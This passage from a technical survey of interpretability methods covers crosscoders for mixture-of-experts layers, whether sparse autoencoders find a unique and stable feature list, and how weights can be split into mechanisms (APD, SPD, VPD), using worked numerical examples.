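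Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of a model, a control that would benefit other comparisons. The relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. Like the same-task ceiling for overlap counts, this control shows how much difference the method measures when there is none.

In several cases, adding a latent's direction to the base model's activations made the base model show the fine-tuned behaviour too. Its later layers could evidently respond to the direction even though the model didn't normally activate it. Labelling a feature as exclusive to one model may therefore describe when that model uses it, without showing that the other model is unable to use it.

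### The matched-input problem inside an MoE layer

It is hard to train a crosscoder on two experts in the same MoE layer. A crosscoder needs the activations of both modules on the same input, and an expert that the router doesn't select produces none. In a layer with 128 experts that selects 8 per token, a router choosing at random would select two given experts together on 8/128 × 7/127, or 0.34 per cent, of tokens. If the router selects only one expert per token, no token provides activations from both.

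Tokens that both experts process can be unrepresentative, so training only on them doesn't fully solve the problem. In the bracket example, suppose one expert handles code and another handles LaTeX. Both detect open brackets, but no token reaches both, so there are no data for matching the two copies. Filling in zeros for the missing activations would be worse. A shared latent would then predict a bracket signal from the LaTeX expert at every open bracket in code, where the recorded value is zero. Training would therefore favour two exclusive latents, and a shared feature would wrongly appear as two exclusive ones purely because of the routing.

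A researcher could instead force both experts to run on every token. But each expert learned only from the tokens it received, so its output on other tokens may be arbitrary. If the LaTeX expert fails to detect brackets in code, it may still have a bracket feature that doesn't work on unfamiliar input. Success would show that the two experts can perform the same function, but the model never uses the LaTeX expert on code. Grant and colleagues found a similar problem with interventions that produce activations the model doesn't normally have.

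Experts are easier to compare than separately trained models because all the experts in a layer read from and write to the same residual stream. Their output directions share the same axes, so a researcher can compare them without matched inputs. The researcher can train one dictionary on each expert, using only the tokens that expert normally receives, and then look for latents that have similar directions in different dictionaries. In the bracket example, the two copies would match exactly.

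*The Router Already Knows* (2026) proposes dictionaries of this kind for a layer with 128 routed experts, of which 8 process each token. Each routed expert has its own small dictionary, and the model's existing router determines which dictionaries are used. For example, the latents in dictionary 76 can be active only when expert 76 runs. One version of the dictionary reconstructs its expert's output, and another predicts that output from the input shared by all the experts. A single dictionary trained on the layer's total output can't separate the experts' contributions this way. The proposal addresses whether the router's choices are useful for learning a dictionary, which is a narrower question than whether the experts are interpretable.

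If each expert has its own dictionary, a feature that two experts share would appear as a latent in each one, and someone would still have to match the two latents. Similar output directions don't prove that the latents represent the same feature, because two experts might promote a closing bracket in response to different inputs. Comparing the inputs that activate each latent would help tell these cases apart. Failing to find a match is even weaker evidence about whether the experts share a feature, because training the same dictionary twice can produce different latents.

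## Checking whether a learned feature list is the true one

Matching latents across modules is useful only if each dictionary lists the features the modules really have. A dictionary can rebuild every activation perfectly and still contain the wrong entries.

### A shared part with no entry of its own

Suppose module A always outputs s + a and module B always outputs s + b, where s, a and b are perpendicular and have lengths 3, 1 and 1. The modules share s, while a belongs only to A and b only to B. An SAE trained on the outputs of both modules could learn either of two lists, with each entry scaled to length 1:

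| Dictionary | Latents active per input | Total activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, a, b | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| s + a, s + b | 1 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0 |

Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents favour the shorter list. That list has no entry for s, although s accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length of every output. Its two entries have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A researcher who counts latents as the same feature when their similarity is above 0.7 would merge the two entries and miss a and b. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would keep the entries separate, but the researcher would then miss s.

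The wrong list also makes ablation misleading. Removing the direction s + a changes module B's output from s + b to 0.1s − 0.9a + b, even though the dictionary implies that only module A should be affected. The ablation removes nine-tenths of s from B's output and adds a component along a that B never produces.

The example sets the SAE's constant offset to zero. With a free offset, the SAE could store s there, because s is present on every input, but s would still have no latent. In small simulations, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) found that the offset regularly absorbed part of any feature that lacked a latent.

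A better training method would not help, because the data contain only two different vectors. Even a researcher who knew that the outputs had a common part couldn't identify it. The vector s + (a + b)/2 would fit the data just as well as s, with (a − b)/2 as A's private part and (b − a)/2 as B's.

More varied data can separate the parts, but not every kind of variation is enough. If s sometimes occurs alone, the list {s, s + a, s + b} still needs only one latent per input, and its latent for s is inactive whenever a or b is present. Varying the relative strengths of the parts is more informative. Suppose A sometimes outputs 0.5s + 2a. Building this from s and s + a would take 2(s + a) − 1.5s, which most SAEs can't produce because they don't allow negative activations. If the strengths vary so freely that each part sometimes occurs with almost none of the other, {s, a, b} has the lowest total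 activation of any three-entry list that fits the data.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse coding theory, which predates SAEs, gives conditions under which an activation has only one sparse code. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active latents. If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k entries that equals zero, so the spark would be at most 2k.

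In the superposition example, the three directions at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, so their spark is 3. Every code is unique when k = 1, but not when k = 2, because f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the spark of a large dictionary, so researchers often use the *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different entries. Codes are unique if

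k < ½ (1 + 1/μ),

a result that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits to Donoho and Elad. A coherence of 0.1 guarantees uniqueness for up to five active latents, and a coherence of 0.9 for only one. In n dimensions, the coherence of a long list can't fall much below 1/√n. For 2,500 dimensions, that is 0.02, which covers 25 active latents at best, and many SAEs use more. The bound is cautious, however, and codes are often unique well beyond it.

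These conditions apply to finding codes when the dictionary is known. Finding the dictionary as well requires varied data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that if the spark condition holds, k × C(m, k)² suitable samples are enough to determine m entries up to order and scale. (C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m.) This is 940,800 samples for 16 entries with three active, and about 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 entries with 32 active. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't be used to show that an SAE of that size has found the true dictionary.

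Varied combinations of features help because their intersections can reveal single features. If s and a vary independently, A's outputs fill a plane, and B's outputs fill another plane in the same way. The planes meet in one line, the direction of s, so the overlap between the modules helps to locate the shared feature. Locating a is harder because it requires cases where a occurs without s. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

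In the worked example, the list {s, a, b} meets the geometric conditions perfectly, with a coherence of 0, but it fails because a and b never occur without s. Overlapping modules make this failure likely, since a private feature that is active whenever its module runs always occurs with whatever that module shares with others. Routing can add to the problem, because two experts' private features never occur together if no token reaches both experts. If the SAE learns s + a and s + b instead, their coherence of 0.9 weakens the guarantee for everything else in the dictionary.

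### Different seeds, different lists

If training finds the one true feature list, it should find the same list on every run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

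Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained with different seeds on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

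One explanation is that the network has more features than any SAE can list, so each run finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose support this with their finding that many unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

Another explanation is that several lists describe the same activity equally well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them spread across the space and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared with probability of about 0.25. The subspace these 20 features occupied was partly consistent across seeds. The spark condition predicts this result, because any three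 directions in a plane are linearly dependent. In such a case, a researcher could trust the plane but not the individual directions.

Too little training data also makes lists unstable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match in the reference was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so a researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off would stop before the list was stable.

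Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a learned feature list is the true one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, more than twice the typical number of active features, so the planted list was unique in principle and the three failures came from the SAEs and their training.

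### Different sizes, different lists

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. Earlier researchers had observed *feature splitting*, in which a latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In one case, a latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

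If larger SAEs only split the features of smaller ones, they would describe the same information in finer detail. To test whether they also find new information, Leask and colleagues developed *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent is new if adding it lowers the reconstruction error. If the error rises, the latent repeats information the smaller SAE already has, so the researchers use it to replace the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE.

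In the worked example, a small SAE with one latent would do best with the direction s + (a + b)/2, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every output. Adding the latent s + a from the larger SAE to the reconstruction of A's output raises the error to 9.5, because the reconstruction then includes s twice. Replacing the small SAE's latent with s + a and s + b reduces the error to 0.

Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. In the GPT-2 comparison they plotted, latents from the larger SAE that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their closest counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error when added to it. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, because the latent s + a has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the small SAE's direction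 and would count as a repetition even though it adds information about a.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggested that the larger SAEs had combined them. For example, a dictionary for coloured shapes could represent a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square", but a single "blue square" latent would reduce that to one. To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

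The entry s + a is a mixture of the same kind, but a meta-SAE also needs a variety of mixtures containing s to separate s from a. Given only s + a and s + b, it could give each entry its own latent. If many modules contributed entries of the form s + something, and the meta-SAE had fewer latents than entries, giving s its own latent would help it reconstruct them.

No choice of dictionary size avoids all of these errors. *Feature absorption* occurs when a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on Detroit because the Detroit latent already includes the general direction. Pressure for sparsity causes absorption, which is worse in wider SAEs. Chanin and colleagues identified the opposite problem, *feature hedging*, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent to reduce its reconstruction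 error.

In one simulation, a single latent had to represent two perpendicular features of length 1. The first was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and the second appeared only on a fifth of those. A latent along the first feature alone would leave an average squared error of 0.05. Mixing the first and second features in a ratio of about four to one lowers the error to 0.038, and the trained SAE learned roughly this mixture. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly when they were correlated but neither implied the other. It failed when one implied the other, because of absorption.

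Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. If the old latents had been pure, the new latents should not have changed them. The old latents moved most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement shrank as the SAEs grew, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

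### Attempts to make the list reproducible

Other researchers see instability as a fault that better training can correct. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that every SAE study should measure agreement between runs. Their score pairs the entries of two dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose do, and averages the absolute cosine similarities:

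PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)|, over the m matched pairs.

On 16 planted features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the planted directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. On language-model activations, TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

That result can be consistent with an overlap of 30 or 42 per cent, because it is an average, while overlap counts the pairs above a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The groups do disagree about architecture. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than those with an L1 penalty. Differences in the groups' models, dictionary sizes and training lengths may explain the disagreement.

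Different seeds can also consistently learn the wrong features. In the worked example, every seed could learn {s + a, s + b}, which would give a PW-MCC of 1. That dictionary would score only (0.95 + 0.32)/2 = 0.63 when matched against the planted list {s, a, b}. Song and colleagues found that the two scores agreed closely in their simulations, but they drew the active features at random, so no feature depended on another.

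Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, impose an order on the latents by training an SAE to reconstruct its input from only the latents before a cut-off, for many different cut-offs. Frequent features should then come first. With 100 planted features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's latents had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE was more stable than its closest competitors for the early latents but less stable on average over all 4,096.

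Ordering would help in the worked example, because the first latent would have to serve both modules on its own. The best direction for that is again s + (a + b)/2, which has a cosine of 0.97 with s. This gives the shared part an entry, but with a little hedging. Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Matryoshka SAEs, a related design that also requires the first part of the list to work alone.

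In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) present a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active. They prove that a simplified version recovers every true feature when the data follow their statistical model. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version learned more consistent features than the standard methods did. The proof applies to real activations only if they follow the statistical model, and nobody can check that without knowing the features.

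In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aim for repeated training to give nearly the same dictionary and the same activations, which researchers can verify. Matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching activations. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents, so two runs could learn the same directions but differ in which inputs they mark as containing a feature.

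Their remedy requires any set of latents that appears in two observed codes taken together to be nearly perpendicular, in the sense that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z that uses only those latents, where D is the decoder matrix and δ is small. Checking only the combinations that occur makes the condition measurable. The data must also be varied enough that no two latents always occur together, so the constant outputs of modules A and B would still defeat the method. In their experiments, the modified SAEs had lower reconstruction error and better stability than TopK ones.

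### A test for atomic features

Repeated training can't distinguish true features from stable mixtures. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) therefore assume that atomic features exist and work out what SAEs should then find. They use the usual model, in which each activation is a sum of at most K features from a list of M. If the data cover every combination of K features richly enough, any list of fewer than M features that fits the data exactly must use at least 2K features on some input. An exactly fitting list of any size must use at least K features on some input.

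They also prove what they call the recovery principle. An SAE with too few latents for all M features should still learn the most common ones, as long as its sparsity is appropriate and no feature always accompanies another. Under these conditions, it should learn any feature that occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features beyond its capacity combined. They tested three predictions that follow from this, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector).

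The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE will persist in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data will share the features common to both datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

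The third prediction concerns general features and their special cases, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ab". A very small SAE should have one latent for the whole family, a medium one should have only mixtures of the general and special features, and a large one should have separate latents for both. As SAE size increases, the general feature would therefore seem to disappear and then return. Peng and colleagues found cases of this, including the prefix "a", and recovery was best at the two largest sizes. When they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, the dip in recovery disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting that others attribute to SAE size.

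These results weaken the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, but other explanations could account for some of them. Mixtures can also persist, since the entry s + a would appear at every SAE size and in every dataset where s and a kept the same proportions. Under the theory, s + a and s + b would then count as the atoms, because they give the shortest description of the data. The theorem's guarantee is also much weaker than the observed persistence. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the size of the SAE. The tests cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream of ordinary language models as a next step.

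### Whether a true list exists

Peng and colleagues think a true list exists and that current SAEs miss parts of it because they are too small or too sparse. Paulo and Belrose think an SAE gives one useful way, among many, of dividing up the activations. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Others look for units in the weights instead of the activations.

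The pragmatic view is appealing for overlapping modules because the entries someone needs depend on their purpose. Someone who wants to remove what A and B have in common needs an entry for s, while someone who only wants to tell their outputs apart can use s + a and s + b. But purpose doesn't make every list equally good, because a dictionary without a separate entry for a will predict some outputs wrongly if the strengths of s and a vary independently.

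A more radical objection is that some features aren't single directions. For example, the latents for the days of the week in GPT-2 reconstruct activations that form a circle. An SAE has to cover such a shape with flat pieces, and the boundaries between them may depend on the seed and dictionary size. Nelson and colleagues accept this but argue that the pieces can still be reproducible if the data cover the curve densely and the reconstruction is good.

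Peng and colleagues reply that curves don't rule out atoms, because ordinary features whose strengths rise and fall together can also trace a curve. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that the two views are compatible, but it doesn't show which description the network uses. Larger SAEs should keep dividing the curve into smaller pieces if it is the real unit, but should eventually stop if atoms underlie it.

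### Several seeds, several sizes and planted features

A practitioner can find out which of her claims depend on one particular dictionary, even though she can't settle that dispute for a single network. The easiest check is to retrain the SAE with different seeds and report what fraction of latents match across runs in both encoder and decoder. For a claim about one feature, only that latent's matches matter. If it has none, she can check whether a small group of latents spans the same subspace in each run and, if so, make the claim about the subspace instead.

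The SAEs being compared must start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. Some of the apparent agreement between its dictionaries may come from that choice. The data should vary as well, because a mixture such as s + a can look stable until the data includes text in which s or a appears without the other.

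Next, she can vary the dictionary size and the number of active latents separately, since changing both at once would hide which one causes a latent to split. High cosine similarities between related entries suggest that they contain a common part. Peng and colleagues found that the median cosine among latents for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a" was 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072. This difference would be expected if the larger SAE had moved the common part into its own entry.

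A learned feature list can be checked against a known answer only when the features were planted. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features. The standard version has 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two scores for this benchmark. One measures whether the SAE's directions match the planted ones, and the other measures whether its latents are active on the right inputs.

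Both scores are necessary. Suppose s is present on 100 inputs, but absorption stops its latent from firing on 60 of them. The latent's direction still has a cosine of 1 with the true one, and its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.4. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is therefore 0.57. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that one type of SAE with a more powerful encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the planted features.

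For overlapping modules, the planted data should include a shared direction that always accompanies a private one, since this is the case that causes trouble. The practitioner can then gradually make the two vary more independently until the SAE learns a separate latent for each. If the features in her real modules are more tightly linked than the planted ones were at that point, a missing shared latent is not evidence that the modules have nothing in common.

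## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, and even a stable list of features doesn't show how the network computes them. Some researchers therefore look for units in the weights, which store everything the network learns in training and stay the same from one input to the next.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same dimension. Each vector in the sum is a candidate mechanism. Suppose one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue. It may involve neurons in several layers, but a single vector can contain all the weights involved. Removing that vector should change the network's output on inputs that require the fact and on no others. The weights of one neuron can also be divided among several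 mechanisms, so the method can in principle handle overlapping components.

### Three requirements

Since any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways, Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- *Faithfulness*: the parts add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: reproducing the output on any one input takes as few parts as possible.
- *Simplicity*: each part involves few layers and has a low rank in each. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads.)

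Dropping any of the three requirements, faithfulness, minimality or simplicity, makes the task trivial. The whole network, taken as one part, is faithful and minimal but not simple. A list of single weights is faithful and simple, but most inputs would need an enormous number of them. The requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest. Here the description covers the weights that the network uses on each input.

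In the superposition example with three features in two dimensions, the weight matrix has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), with one column per feature. Splitting it by columns gives three parts, and an input with a single feature needs only one of them. Splitting it by rows gives only two parts, but the second and third features each need both. The requirements therefore select the column split, which has more parts than there are dimensions, just as an SAE's dictionary has more entries than the activation space has dimensions.

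### From whole vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) trains the parts with one loss for each requirement. The first loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network using only the sum of the k parts with the highest estimates, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third loss penalises parts that spread over many directions or layers.

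*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three weaknesses of APD. Every part is as large as the whole network, so splitting a network with a million weights into 1,000 parts requires storing a billion numbers. The method finds the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, and k is hard to choose when nobody knows how many mechanisms an input needs. Gradients also often predict poorly what would happen if a part were missing.

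Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, over the pieces c.

Each piece reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, describing a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A mechanism that spans several layers or has a rank above one consists of several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

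Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance g_c, from 0 (removable on this input) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each piece by a random mask,

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The total loss is

L = L_faith + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ |g_c|ᵖ.

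L_faith is the squared error in the weights. L_all measures how much the output changes when masks apply to every layer at once, and L_layer does the same for one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero.

Partial ablation prevents one kind of false split. Suppose a weight of 3 is used on both code and LaTeX inputs, and a decomposition replaces it with a code piece of 3, a LaTeX piece of 3 and a leftover piece of −3. The pieces add up to 3, and keeping only the piece marked as important gives the right output on every input. But if the masks on a code input leave the LaTeX piece at half strength and remove the leftover, the weight becomes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and the output is wrong. Splitting the weight into two pieces of 1.5 would avoid the error, but both pieces would then be necessary on every input, which doubles the importance penalty.

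### Networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first stores more input features than it has hidden dimensions, and APD found one part per feature. The second computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, and APD found one part per function. In the third, these functions span several layers, and a single part still captured each one. In all three networks, the recovered parts matched the mechanisms up to a small error.

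Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD also recovered the mechanisms in these networks, without shrinking the learned weights as APD tends to. It succeeded on two harder cases where APD struggled: a superposition network with an extra identity matrix in the middle, and a deeper version of the cross-layer network. However, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct mechanisms to group the pieces, so the tests don't show that SPD can find multi-piece mechanisms without that knowledge.

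### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers. Each input was a random sequence that ended with a special token, which also appeared once earlier, and the model had to predict the token that followed the first appearance. To do this, the model must first record, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. At the final position, it must then find that earlier position and copy the identity of the token there.

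In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which positions the layer copies information from, and the value matrix determines what it copies. SPD found one piece in each of these matrices except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith say that matrix needs more than one piece because the last step must distinguish 128 possible tokens, which one direction can't do. The decomposed model's output and second-layer attention pattern nearly matched the original's, but its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably, so similar outputs didn't guarantee similar internal steps.

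They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Removing two pieces that were active on Bryant's name made "basketball" much less likely and barely affected "golf". Removing a piece active on "Woods" did the reverse, which makes this a double dissociation between two facts in the same MLP block. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, so the removal affected only the direction from athlete to sport. With so little data, though, the decomposition can write new computations into weights that neither sentence uses. Christensen and Smith discouraged this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

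### A complete language model

The four-layer language model in the earlier bracket examples comes from VPD, a 2026 successor to SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging masks, because random masks can miss rare combinations that ruin the output. On average, the model needed 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces per token.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when its loss equaled that of the pieces.

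| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together are almost equivalent to the model, but the pieces selected for each token leave out a good deal. The gap was larger under a search for damaging masks. The divergence between the original and masked models' predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a search tailored to one input can add up many tiny interferences that normally cancel.

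In their study of "The princess lost her crown", the damaging masks showed that a short list of sufficient pieces can leave out most of the computation that affects the answer. Six pieces were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But the worst masks on the remaining pieces reduced it to less than 0.0005. Selecting pieces to withstand such masks increased the number to 150, and the probability with the worst masks applied was then 0.443.

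### Shared mechanisms: once, split or merged

A small matrix shows how these losses handle a mechanism that two tasks partly share. Suppose the matrix receives one signal for code and another for LaTeX, never both at once. It outputs s + a for code and s + b for LaTeX, where s has length 3 and a and b have length 1. These are the same outputs as those of the two modules in the earlier SAE example. The matrix's rows are (3, 3), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

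VPD adds a frequency penalty, which for N inputs and pieces that are either fully important or unimportant comes to

(1/N) Σ n_c log₂(1 + n_c),

where n_c is the number of inputs that need piece c. The table compares three decompositions for 50 code and 50 LaTeX inputs.

| Pieces | Needed per input | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s + a for code, s + b for LaTeX | 1 | 5.7 |
| One s for both, a, b | 2 | 12.3 |
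| s for code, s for LaTeX, a, b | 2 | 11.3 |

All three are faithful and consist of rank-one pieces. Both penalties favour the first, in which the shared part merges with its partners. An SAE would learn the same list from the outputs. This list is a defensible description of the weights, since this matrix never writes s alone, but it doesn't help someone who wants to remove only what the tasks share.

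The shared part does get its own piece if the matrix receives a separate signal for it. Let x be a signal present in both kinds of text, y a signal for code, and z a signal for LaTeX, all varying independently in strength. The matrix writes 3 units along s for each unit of x, and writes y along a and z along b. The outputs for code now fill a plane, which a single rank-one piece can't produce. The decomposition also can't use separate copies of s for code and LaTeX, because x looks the same in both and would activate both copies. The mechanism for s therefore appears once.

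In Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, two attention behaviours share a single query piece in the second layer, which is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens. Together with a key piece that is important on 99.8 per cent of tokens, it directs attention to recent tokens. With another key piece, active mainly on punctuation, brackets and common connecting words, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Both behaviours extend over several attention heads, so counting heads would have made one shared operation look like several.

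When "prince" replaces "princess" in the sentence about the crown, some of the selected pieces stay the same. The selection for "her" had 150 pieces and the selection for "his" had 160, with 95 appearing in both at the same position (a Jaccard index of 0.44). The shared pieces included a route that detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns, but the pieces that carry femaleness from "princess" to the next token were absent for "prince".

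Merging also occurs in practice. Some pieces seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. One piece in the femaleness route was also active in scientific text. The frequency penalty is meant to separate such cases, because it penalizes one piece used on 100 inputs more than two pieces used on 50 each. But it can also split a shared mechanism. If the matrix in the example wrote only s, the penalty would be 6.7 for a single piece that handles both tasks and 5.7 in total for separate code and LaTeX copies. The two copies would then look like duplication, even though only the penalty had separated them.

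### Grouping, settings and uniqueness

To group pieces into full mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues again minimise a description length,

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + αrᵢ), over the k groups.

Here sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i matters, rᵢ is its total rank, and α sets the cost of rank relative to the cost of naming a group. For two equally frequent pieces, merging shortens the description if

α < c log₂ k / (2(1 − c)),

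where c is the probability that one matters when the other does. With 10,000 groups and c = 0.5, the limit is about 6.6. An α of 5 therefore merges the two pieces, and an α of 10 keeps them apart. The principle doesn't determine α, and the researchers didn't tune it carefully. Their grouping also considers only pieces that matter on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query acts on one token and whose key acts on another.

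The decomposition collapses if the importance penalty is too high, and pieces remain polysemantic if the frequency penalty is too low. The number of available pieces matters less. When the researchers increased it eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active latents in transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a block's output from its input, grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This difference is good evidence that the decomposition avoids the feature splitting seen in SAEs.

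The number of pieces can be stable even when the pieces themselves differ. Across five random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a piece and its closest match was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for those read, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole pieces, which must match in both the direction read and the direction written, it was 0.28. Standard transcoders with one dictionary per layer reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, reached only 0.35 to 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

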